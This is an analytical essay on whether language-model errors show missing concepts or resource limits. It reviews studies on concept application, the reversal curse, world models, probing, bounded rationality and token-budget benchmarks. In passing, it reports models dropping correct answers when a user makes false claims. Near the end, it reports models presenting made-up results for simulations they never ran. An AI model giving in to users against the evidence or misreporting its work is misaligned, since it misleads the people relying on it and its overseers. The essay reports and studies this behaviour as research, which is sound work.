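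The argument depends on people misunderstanding concepts in regular ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal a person's misunderstanding, and an exam doesn't have to cover every case. If a model can pass the exam and still misapply the concept in ways no person would, the exam doesn't test the model's understanding.

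The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got about 28 percent of classification questions wrong, where guessing would get half of them wrong. It also failed 40 percent of the time when it had to produce an example, and 40 percent when it had to edit one. (The paper doubles the classification figure, so that guessing scores 1.)

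*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human comparison group. The criticism is fair, since the study's argument rests on a claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the point about definitions by also requiring several correct classifications before they credited a model with the concept. Performance on further questions improved only modestly. The post also halves the error rates for producing and editing examples, which makes the models look better than they were, because the paper had doubled only the classification rates in its table.

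To find out whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept, the researchers asked them to write an example or a non-example and then, in a separate session, to classify it. In another test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them rightly or slightly wrongly as instructed, and then graded the answers. The table converts the published scores back into plain percentages:

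| Model | Misjudged its own example | Gave its own answer an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2% | 25% |

The results don't establish Mancoridis and colleagues' conclusion that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. A model with a single, correct concept of rhyme could write a bad verse by accident and then recognise that it was bad, which the test would count as a conflict. GPT-4o correctly judged its own verse, which is, if anything, evidence that it had the concept. Rhyme and syllable counts also depend on sounds and spellings that tokens don't show directly, so some of the literary errors may come from the input.

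The reasoning models rarely disagreed with their own examples, which suggests that some of this incoherence is resource-limited. But they were also trained differently, and they did worse than their counterparts at grading, perhaps because they wrote harder questions. A better test would have one model write and judge each example several times, with reasoning on and off, to separate slips from a stable misconception.

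### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent. Given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33 percent of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success.

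The researchers then trained models on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." The largest GPT-3 model answered 96.7 percent of questions correctly when they followed the order of the training sentence, but only 0.1 percent when they reversed it. When the training sentence began with the name and the question asked for that name, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. This looks like an ideal case of a persistent error that reveals a missing concept, since anyone who understands "A is B" can infer "B is A".

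But the models easily reversed the fact when the prompt contained it. They failed because they could not retrieve it from memory when they started from the other end.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the meaning of a relation from the order of the words. They trained small networks on invented families, and for some of these the text said only that A is the father of B. In the best conditions, the networks named A's son correctly over 95 percent of the time, which required them to turn "father" into "son". They named B's father correctly only about half the time, although the training text had stated who he was. The question about the son starts with A, as the training sentence did, whereas the question about the father starts with B. So the networks could invert the relation but had trouble retrieving it in reverse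 order. The experiment doesn't show that the same holds for large models trained on ordinary text.

Changes to training can reduce the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues reduced it without reversed text by adding sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with a billion parameters went from almost no correct reversals to 50 percent. The model was the same size with and without the added sentences, so too little computation could not have caused all its errors.

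Training a model to reverse facts may not give it the single representation of each fact that one would expect a person to have. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in blanks on either side of a relation, which greatly improved their ability to reverse facts. But the internal states with which the models retrieved a fact and its reverse were far apart. In one type of model, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts. The models seemed to have stored two separate entries, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them.

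Recent large models have a much smaller gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of facts in the direct order and 74 percent in reverse. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models compared. The paper concludes that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it, but that doesn't quite follow. If "Tom Cruise" is one of the options, a model can recall the mother of each person listed and pick the one whose mother matches. The result shows that the model has the fact and can use it, but the association might still run in only one direction.

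### Missing rules and fragile rules

A model may also answer correctly at first and then change its answer. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) distinguish rule absence, where a model doesn't work out the relationship a question depends on, from rule fragility, where it answers correctly but switches when somebody disagrees without giving a reason. They studied models that answer questions about images. A program generated each image together with its answer, so the answer key didn't depend on human judgment.

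Ten models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, answered questions on geometry, physics and optics. The researchers then replayed each answer and added a false claim from the user. After they subtracted the changes that occurred without any such claim, the rate at which models abandoned correct answers ranged from 6.2 to 72.8 percentage points. Accuracy varied far less, from 41 to 69 percent.

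A model that never changes its answers isn't necessarily reasoning well. Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned the fewest correct answers, but it also corrected the fewest wrong ones. Grok 4.6 abandoned only slightly more correct answers and fixed many more wrong ones, so it seems to have been better at distinguishing the two.

These categories describe behaviour, as Jawaid and colleagues acknowledge, and the same behaviour can have different causes. A model may answer wrongly because it misperceived the image, rather than because it lacks the rule. It may also answer correctly by guessing, in which case changing its answer when challenged doesn't show that it abandoned a rule. Guessing is a serious possibility here, because four of the ten models scored less than 13 points above what they would have achieved by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. An experimenter could reduce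 the problem by challenging a model only on questions that it had already answered correctly several times with different numbers and positions.

Extra computation may do little when a model can apply a rule but does so unreliably. If training has taught the model to agree with users, for example, longer reasoning may just help it find a reason to agree. It would then keep making the error when a user objects, even though it could apply the rule when nobody did.

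### Good predictions without the right structure

A network can also predict something very well without recovering the structure that produces it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examined two networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, one from championship games and the other from artificially generated games. When the experimenters replaced a network's chosen move with a different legal move, the network trained on generated games kept playing almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

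The championship network's training data presumably included few of the odd positions that a random legal move creates, so its failure may reflect a gap in its knowledge of the board more than a complete lack of it. Either way, a test on ordinary games would have missed the problem.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined the same question in astronomy. A transformer trained on the orbits of planets predicted their paths very accurately. The experimenters then gave it a small amount of new information about the forces involved and tested how it extrapolated. The formula that best fitted its predicted forces was nonsensical and did not resemble Newton's law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that training on as many as 20 billion tokens had not helped.

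Networks that did better on this kind of test also learned related tasks better. But the test measures what a network learns most readily from a few examples, so the network might hold some information about forces that this training didn't bring out.

Arithmetic is an example from ordinary language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how models do short calculations in a single pass. They found many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit it. Together these rules of thumb accounted for most of the correct answers, and the researchers found no general procedure for addition. Rules like these could easily leave gaps that more samples wouldn't fill, but a model that writes out long addition digit by digit needs only sums that the rules already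 cover.

Even networks that produce the same correct output can be organised completely differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that produce the same picture, some from an open-ended evolutionary process and others trained in the usual way. Individual parts of the evolved networks tended to control meaningful features of the picture, while the conventionally trained networks split up those features and mixed them together, which the researchers call a fractured, entangled representation. They suspect that large models have the same flaw and that it limits how well those models generalise, but their experiment on single pictures can't establish that.

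### Looking for the information inside

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model has a poor representation or uses a good one badly, so researchers also examine its internal states. In probing, they train a small classifier to read some fact from those states, as in the studies of letter information. Yetman explains that the classifier has to be small because a powerful one might compute the answer from clues that the model can't use, though a small one can miss information in a complicated form.

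A probe can also score well by detecting something other than what it was meant to find. Yetman describes a study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes on a LLaMA model seemed to distinguish true statements from false ones. When the researchers added "not" to the statements, accuracy fell sharply, and some probes did worse than chance. The probes had probably detected something that tended to accompany truth in the original statements.

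To find out whether a model uses the information in its internal state, an experimenter has to change that state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Neel Nanda and colleagues first used a probe to find how an Othello network represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then altered the network's internal state so that one square changed owner, but left the list of moves in the input unchanged. The network's next moves fitted the altered board, so it had been using this representation to choose them.

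The same method can help to locate the source of a persistent error:

| What the probe reads | What the experimenter does | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right information | Strengthens it, or weakens something that competes with it | The answer becomes correct | The model wasn't using the information properly |
| The wrong information | Corrects it | The answer becomes correct | The representation was wrong, but later steps work |
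| The right information | Strengthens it | The answer stays wrong | Later steps ignore or misuse the information |
| Nothing | Tries other probes | Still nothing | The information may be missing |

An intervention that corrects a model's answer doesn't show that the model already had the information if the experimenter supplied it. For example, writing "three" into the state of a model that is counting the r's in "strawberry" would show that later layers can report a count, but not that the model had counted correctly. Failed interventions are also ambiguous, because networks often contain several copies of the same information and changing one may have no visible effect.

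A model's written reasoning sometimes shows the same failure to use information, without a probe. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had falsified. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model wrote down the flaw but still accepted the definition. One altered definition said that a standby element takes over after a failure but omitted that the failure must be in the primary element. A charitable reader might fill that gap, so the model could have been answering a different question from the one the experimenters intended.

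### What counts as a defect?

Suppose a model accepts both that sixty-one is less than seventy-two and that it is greater, and no extra computation, information or rewording changes this. One could conclude that the model has no concept of "less than", because part of having the concept is arguably seeing that the two claims can't both be true. The model would then have no view of numbers, rather than an unusual one.

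Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding a concept as sorting every relevant case correctly, so a single error shows that a model doesn't fully understand it. This suggests that the model's representations are at fault. The standard is clear but very strict, because it makes no allowance for slips.

It may be fairer to say that the model has a partial concept, or one that works only in certain settings. For example, it might compare prices correctly and go wrong only when asked to accept or reject a sentence on its own. Yetman argues that we always judge an ability within some normal range. Nobody explaining why Saul makes friends easily would test him on jellyfish. Anyone who defends the model this way has to state the range in advance, as with a resource budget, and should also predict where the model will fail next.

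A representation can also be called defective merely because it is unsuited to a task. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. For a driver who stays on the highways, it works as well as a perfect map. Similarly, Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing Newton's law of gravity, and a network that does the same has a representation that is good for predicting orbits but bad for calculating forces. On this view, anyone who calls a representation defective has to say which task it is defective for.

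## When does a computational limit excuse an error?

A computational limit can cause an error without excusing it. In the hardest *CAVEAT* shopping tests, GPT-5.6-Sol always stopped on the first page of results and never bought the right product. Too little searching caused the error, but the model could have gone on to the next page. An error can also be excusable when no computational limit caused it. A model that learned a false date from a normally reliable encyclopedia will repeat it however long it reasons, and most people would blame the encyclopedia.

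Varying a reasoner's computational budget helps show what caused an error. Whether the reasoner is at fault depends on what standard it should have met, and philosophers disagree about how much that standard should depend on what the reasoner can do. Fault here means failing to meet such a standard, as when an engineer finds fault with a bridge, so a language model can be at fault without deserving blame.

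### Should the standard fit the reasoner?

On the strictest view, which *Reason and Rationality* calls the Standard Picture, the norms of reasoning come from logic, probability theory and decision theory. These theories make no allowance for limited time or memory. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation therefore breaks a norm, whether it answers in a single forward pass or after a million tokens of reasoning.

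In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen attacked the conclusions psychologists drew from such norms. He argued that norms of reasoning get their authority from ordinary people's intuitions, once these are put in order. A theory of people's competence has to account for the same intuitions, so the competence and the norms can't conflict. On his view, when people seem to reason badly in an experiment, the cause is a slip, a gap in their education or a mistake by the experimenter. Critics replied that people can have firm intuitions in favour of bad rules, such as expecting heads after a run of tails.

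Even if Cohen's argument is right about people, it doesn't apply to language models. It requires that the people who make the errors also supply the intuitions behind the norms. Nobody derives the rules of probability from GPT-4's intuitions, so GPT-4's competence could conflict with those rules.

Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) argues that something needs only minimal rationality for us to attribute beliefs and desires to it. It must do some of the things that its beliefs and desires make appropriate, but it needn't do all of them or be perfect at deduction. A companion article, *Feasible Inferences*, adds that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular inference is required. A model that misses a hidden conflict among 300 claims can therefore still have beliefs. But this is a threshold for being an agent, and an agent far above it may still reason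 badly, so passing it doesn't excuse the two probabilities of 0.6.

A more direct defence is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so a norm that no finite reasoner can follow isn't binding. Edward Stein examined such arguments in *Without Good Reason* (1996) and concluded that the question of human rationality needs evidence about how people think as well as conceptual argument. If we push this defence too far, it would excuse every error. A calculator with a broken 7 key can't multiply by seven, but that inability is a defect. Claims about what a model can do must also specify the resources available to it, since what the Qwen3 models could do in He and colleagues' rotation puzzle depended on whether they were allowed to write.

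In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel keeps the ideal norms but treats them as standards that limited reasoners approximate. These reasoners can't be perfectly coherent, but getting closer in the right way brings some of the benefits of coherence. For example, if the model lowered both probabilities from 0.6 to 0.52, a bettor's guaranteed profit would fall from 20 cents to 4. This approach measures how bad an error is but doesn't settle whether the model could have done better.

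Approximating an ideal may miss something if the ideal leaves out part of the problem. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, distinguishes reversible idealisations, which only simplify quantities, from degenerate ones, which can't be reversed, and applies this distinction to Cherniak's arguments. Ignoring air resistance is plausibly reversible, since a physicist can add it back. Assuming that a reasoner has unlimited time is arguably degenerate, because such a reasoner never has to decide when to stop thinking, and that decision is a large part of reasoning well for a limited reasoner.

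### The price of thinking

In computer science, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), build the limit into the standard. They reject the common requirement that a program should eventually reach the right choice, because a chess program could satisfy it and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. They propose bounded optimality instead:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

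A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine can run would produce results of higher average value across the situations it may face. Some program always meets this standard, so the standard never requires more than the machine can do.

The standard applies to the program as a whole, not to each decision. Suppose a machine must act before a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. It can use a procedure that takes five seconds and gives a result worth 0.5, or one that takes seven seconds and gives a result worth 0.7. The faster procedure finishes in time 50 percent of the time, for an average value of 0.25, and the slower one 30 percent of the time, for an average of 0.21. A program that uses the faster procedure is therefore the better design, and it isn't at fault when the deadline falls after seven seconds and the slower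 procedure would have given a better result.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. A method of thinking is resource-rational if it has the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the expected cost of thinking:

$$h^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \Big).$$

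H_B is the set of methods that brain B can carry out, and u is the value of the result. The cost term depends on the time t_h that the method takes, the mental resources ρ that it ties up, and λ, what those resources would be worth elsewhere. Doing this calculation before each decision would itself take time, so Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly found good methods in advance. In a language model, training would have to find them.

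In the following invented example, a right answer is worth 10 units, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each further block of reasoning costs 1 unit:

| Further reasoning | Accuracy | Expected benefit | Cost | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| One block | 85% | 8.5 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Two blocks | 88% | 8.8 | 2 | 6.8 |

Stopping at once is a fault because it loses half a unit. Stopping after one block is not a fault, even though the model will still be wrong 15 percent of the time, because correcting some of those errors would take more reasoning than the corrections are worth. The fault doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that stops at once on 100 such questions has stopped too early on all of them, including the 70 it gets right. If a right answer were worth only 5 units, stopping at once would be the right choice, because the first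 block would use 1 unit and gain only 0.75.

This verdict assumes that the model could have known how much the reasoning would help. Lieder and Griffiths allow for ignorance by judging a method against what the reasoner could have learned about its environment. They also accept that a resource-rational person will sometimes stop too soon or think too long, because deciding when to stop itself takes effort. One premature answer is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and a regular pattern of them is much stronger evidence.

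### Could a convenient cost excuse anything?

A defender of the model could say that the first block really took 2 units, which would make stopping at once correct. With enough freedom to choose these amounts, one could excuse any error. In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs similarly complain that researchers assume a shortage of time in one domain, memory in another and attention in a third, and warn that this invites "just-so" theorizing. They would use one constraint everywhere, the amount of information a system can carry.

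Lieder and Griffiths reply that limits on time and memory really are different, and that people should be held to a method only if it is the best one under their actual limits. Researchers should establish those limits independently, for example by measuring processing speed or working memory. If they have to infer a limit from behaviour, they should test it on behaviour that the theory wasn't built to explain.

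If the cost in the example is 2 units, the model should keep reasoning on a question worth 20 when the block improves accuracy by the same amount, because the block would then bring 3 units. If the model stops there too, the excuse fails. Raising the assumed cost to 4 would only redescribe the model's early stopping.

Lieder and Griffiths concede that the resources that reasoning uses are hard to measure and that their models can be hard to falsify in practice. Poor performance can come from a bad method, a tight limit or both, and they recommend separating the two by assuming that the reasoner uses the best method for its limit. This is a sensible way to discover the limit, but it can't settle whether the reasoner is at fault, because it assumes from the start that the method is sound. They say they never set out to prove that people are rational.

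A defender can also adjust the environment in which the behaviour is judged. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may be better suited to the environments in which it evolved than to one where people want to memorise ten-digit numbers. One could similarly defend a model's habit on the grounds that it worked well on the training data. That might explain the error, but a user who asks a different kind of question has no reason to accept it as an excuse.

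Tokens are easy to count, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy a token is worth. Training can fix this rate in advance. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a piece of reasoning by

$$R = \log \frac{P(\text{right answer with the reasoning})}{P(\text{right answer without it})} - \gamma \times \text{tokens}.$$

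Reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.70 to 0.85 adds 0.19 to the reward. If γ, the penalty per token, is 0.0001, then 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1, for a net gain of 0.09, while 3,000 tokens subtract 0.3, for a net loss of 0.11. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly on easy problems and longer on hard ones. The developer chooses γ before the model answers, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to excuse a mistake.

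### Do models spend a budget well?

Some models seem to save computation without any such training. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen3 models 3,000 puzzles, each with 3 to 16 on/off variables. The model received a rule, such as AND, and the results of several trials, and had to find the two variables that determined the result. It could test one pair of variables at a time, or go through the trials and cross off the pairs that each trial ruled out.

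Ruling out pairs takes more bookkeeping, and how much it helps depends on the rule. Ten variables form 45 pairs. If the rule is AND and a trial with four variables on has a positive result, both members of the pair must be among those four, which leaves 6 pairs. If the rule is XOR, where exactly one of the two must be on, the same trial leaves 24.

The models mostly tested one pair at a time on the smallest puzzles and switched to crossing off as the number of variables grew. On XOR and its opposite, XNOR, this shift was weaker in the DeepSeek models and almost absent in the Qwen3 models. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource-rationality emerges from reasoning at length, without any reward for saving tokens.

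The choice of method fits a reasoner that weighs effort against gain. But tokens weren't scarce in this experiment, and the study doesn't compare how many tokens the two methods would have used on the same puzzle. The models may have learned from their training text which method people use for which kind of puzzle. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the reasoning may have got longer on harder puzzles because the models had trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

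When researchers made tokens scarce, the models rationed them poorly. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, set seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with one token budget for the whole exam. The models saw all the questions and their point values at the start and could work in any order. Fan and colleagues then measured how many tokens went to each question. They also gave each question separately to the same model with an equal share of the budget:

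| Questions in the exam | Correlation of tokens with later position | Correlation of tokens with point value | Score compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 2.6 points higher |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.04 | 0.4 points lower |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 5.0 points lower |

The models largely worked through the questions in the order given and put less work into the later ones. When an exam put the hardest questions first and gave them the fewest points, the two strongest models mostly kept to that order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. Telling models to plan made them work seriously on more of the questions, but they still took little account of the points.

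Some of the models' poor token allocation is excusable. In one set of ten-question exams, 32 percent of the tokens went to questions that the same model also failed when allowed up to 40,960 tokens for each, but there was no way to be certain beforehand that an attempt would fail. The models also apparently had no counter showing how many tokens were left. Part of the equal split's advantage may come from its use of separate prompts, which kept the other questions from being a distraction. None of this excuses neglecting the point values, which were in the prompt.

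Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, first measured how often each model solved problems individually at various budgets. They then put six problems together under one budget, either 20 or 80 percent of what the model would normally use, and calculated which allocation should have solved the most. The table gives the average number of programming problems solved out of six, with the 80 percent budget:

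| Model | Without tools | Best allocation | With tools | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.06 | 4.62 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.60 | 3.12 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.68 | 3.48 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

Across six models, three subjects, both budgets and both settings, the calculated allocation beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. In the setting with tools, the models had a running count of their remaining budget. Their shortfall was proportionally smaller in 27 of 36 comparisons, but it didn't disappear.

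The calculated allocation is too strict a standard for finding fault because it relies on knowing each problem's success rate in advance. Those rates also come from only five attempts at each budget, so choosing the highest ones partly selects for luck. An equal split doesn't require knowing the rates. Wang and colleagues report that it beat the models' own allocation at the 80 percent budget without tools, but they give the count as three of the six models in one place and four in another. Their scoring of the equal split is also generous, because it counts a problem as solved if any separate attempt had succeeded within a sixth of the budget. Fan and colleagues ran each question on its equal share, so their comparison is fairer.

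In the setting with tools, Wang and colleagues looked at problems that the best allocation included but the model missed. With the 20 percent budget, the most common reason for four of the six models was that they had used the budget on other problems. With the 80 percent budget, the most common reason for four models was that they stopped after making partial progress, which accounted for 67 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses and 55 percent of GPT-5.5's. The models had solved these problems individually within the budget, so these misses resemble the premature stop in the worked example.

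Wang and colleagues made agents look briefly at every problem before working further on any. This rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score at the 20 percent budget from 2.60 to 4.10, but it lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04, perhaps because a quick look at a mathematics problem doesn't reveal much. Neither August study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whose limit is it?

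Often the model doesn't set its own computational budget. The developer decides how large the network is and how strongly training discourages long answers, a company that uses the model may cap its output, and the user may choose a low effort setting. Russell and Subramanian treat the measure of success as external to the agent, part of the problem that its designer has to solve. A program can therefore be bounded-optimal on a machine that was poorly chosen for the job. Lieder and Griffiths mention a similar question about people, whether evolution should have given us better brains, but with a language model we can ask the people who set the limits to justify them.

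An imposed limit excuses the model only for errors that the limit makes unavoidable. In *R³-Bench*, an equal share of the 20 percent budget without tools would have given GPT-5.5 about 6 tokens for each abstract reasoning problem, so it would be unfair to fault the model for leaving most of them unsolved. But it solved an average of 0.34 problems out of six, while the best allocation would have solved 1.94, so it may still have used its budget badly. Whoever set the budget is responsible for the remaining four or so problems, which even the best allocation would have left unsolved. Testers set such a tight limit deliberately, but setting one in a hospital might be negligent.

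The costs and benefits of reasoning may also fall on different people. In the worked example, the first block of reasoning costs 1 unit and brings 1.5 units of benefit. If the company pays the whole cost but receives only a fifth of the benefit, or 0.3 units, it does better by stopping the model before that block, even though stopping there loses half a unit overall. The formula doesn't specify whose costs and benefits to include. A user who knowingly chooses a cheap, quick setting has accepted some extra errors, but one who doesn't know about the cap has not.

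### Should a model say that it hasn't finished?

A computational limit may excuse a model for not having an answer, but not for presenting a guess as a finished result. In Filbry and colleagues' protein experiments, for example, some models reported made-up results for simulations they had never run.

Whether to give an uncertain answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a right answer is worth g, a wrong one does harm l, and an honest "unfinished" is worth zero. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

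$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}.$$

If a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above two thirds. If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, it should always guess. Fan et al. and Wang et al. both scored wrong and missing answers as zero. This is reasonable for studying how models divide a budget, but training on such scores would not reward a model for saying that it hadn't finished.

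The model also needs a fair estimate of p, and a warning attached to every answer would be useless. A report of what the model did, such as checking 1 of 88 pages of results, would be more helpful. The model has to save a few tokens at the end for this report. Under the 20 percent budget with tools, 27 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses came from a badly formatted or incomplete final submission.

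If the model writes until the limit cuts it off, it can't add a warning, but the software that enforces the limit can label the answer as incomplete or allow a little extra text for a closing statement. Fan and colleagues did something similar when they asked for final answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the limit.
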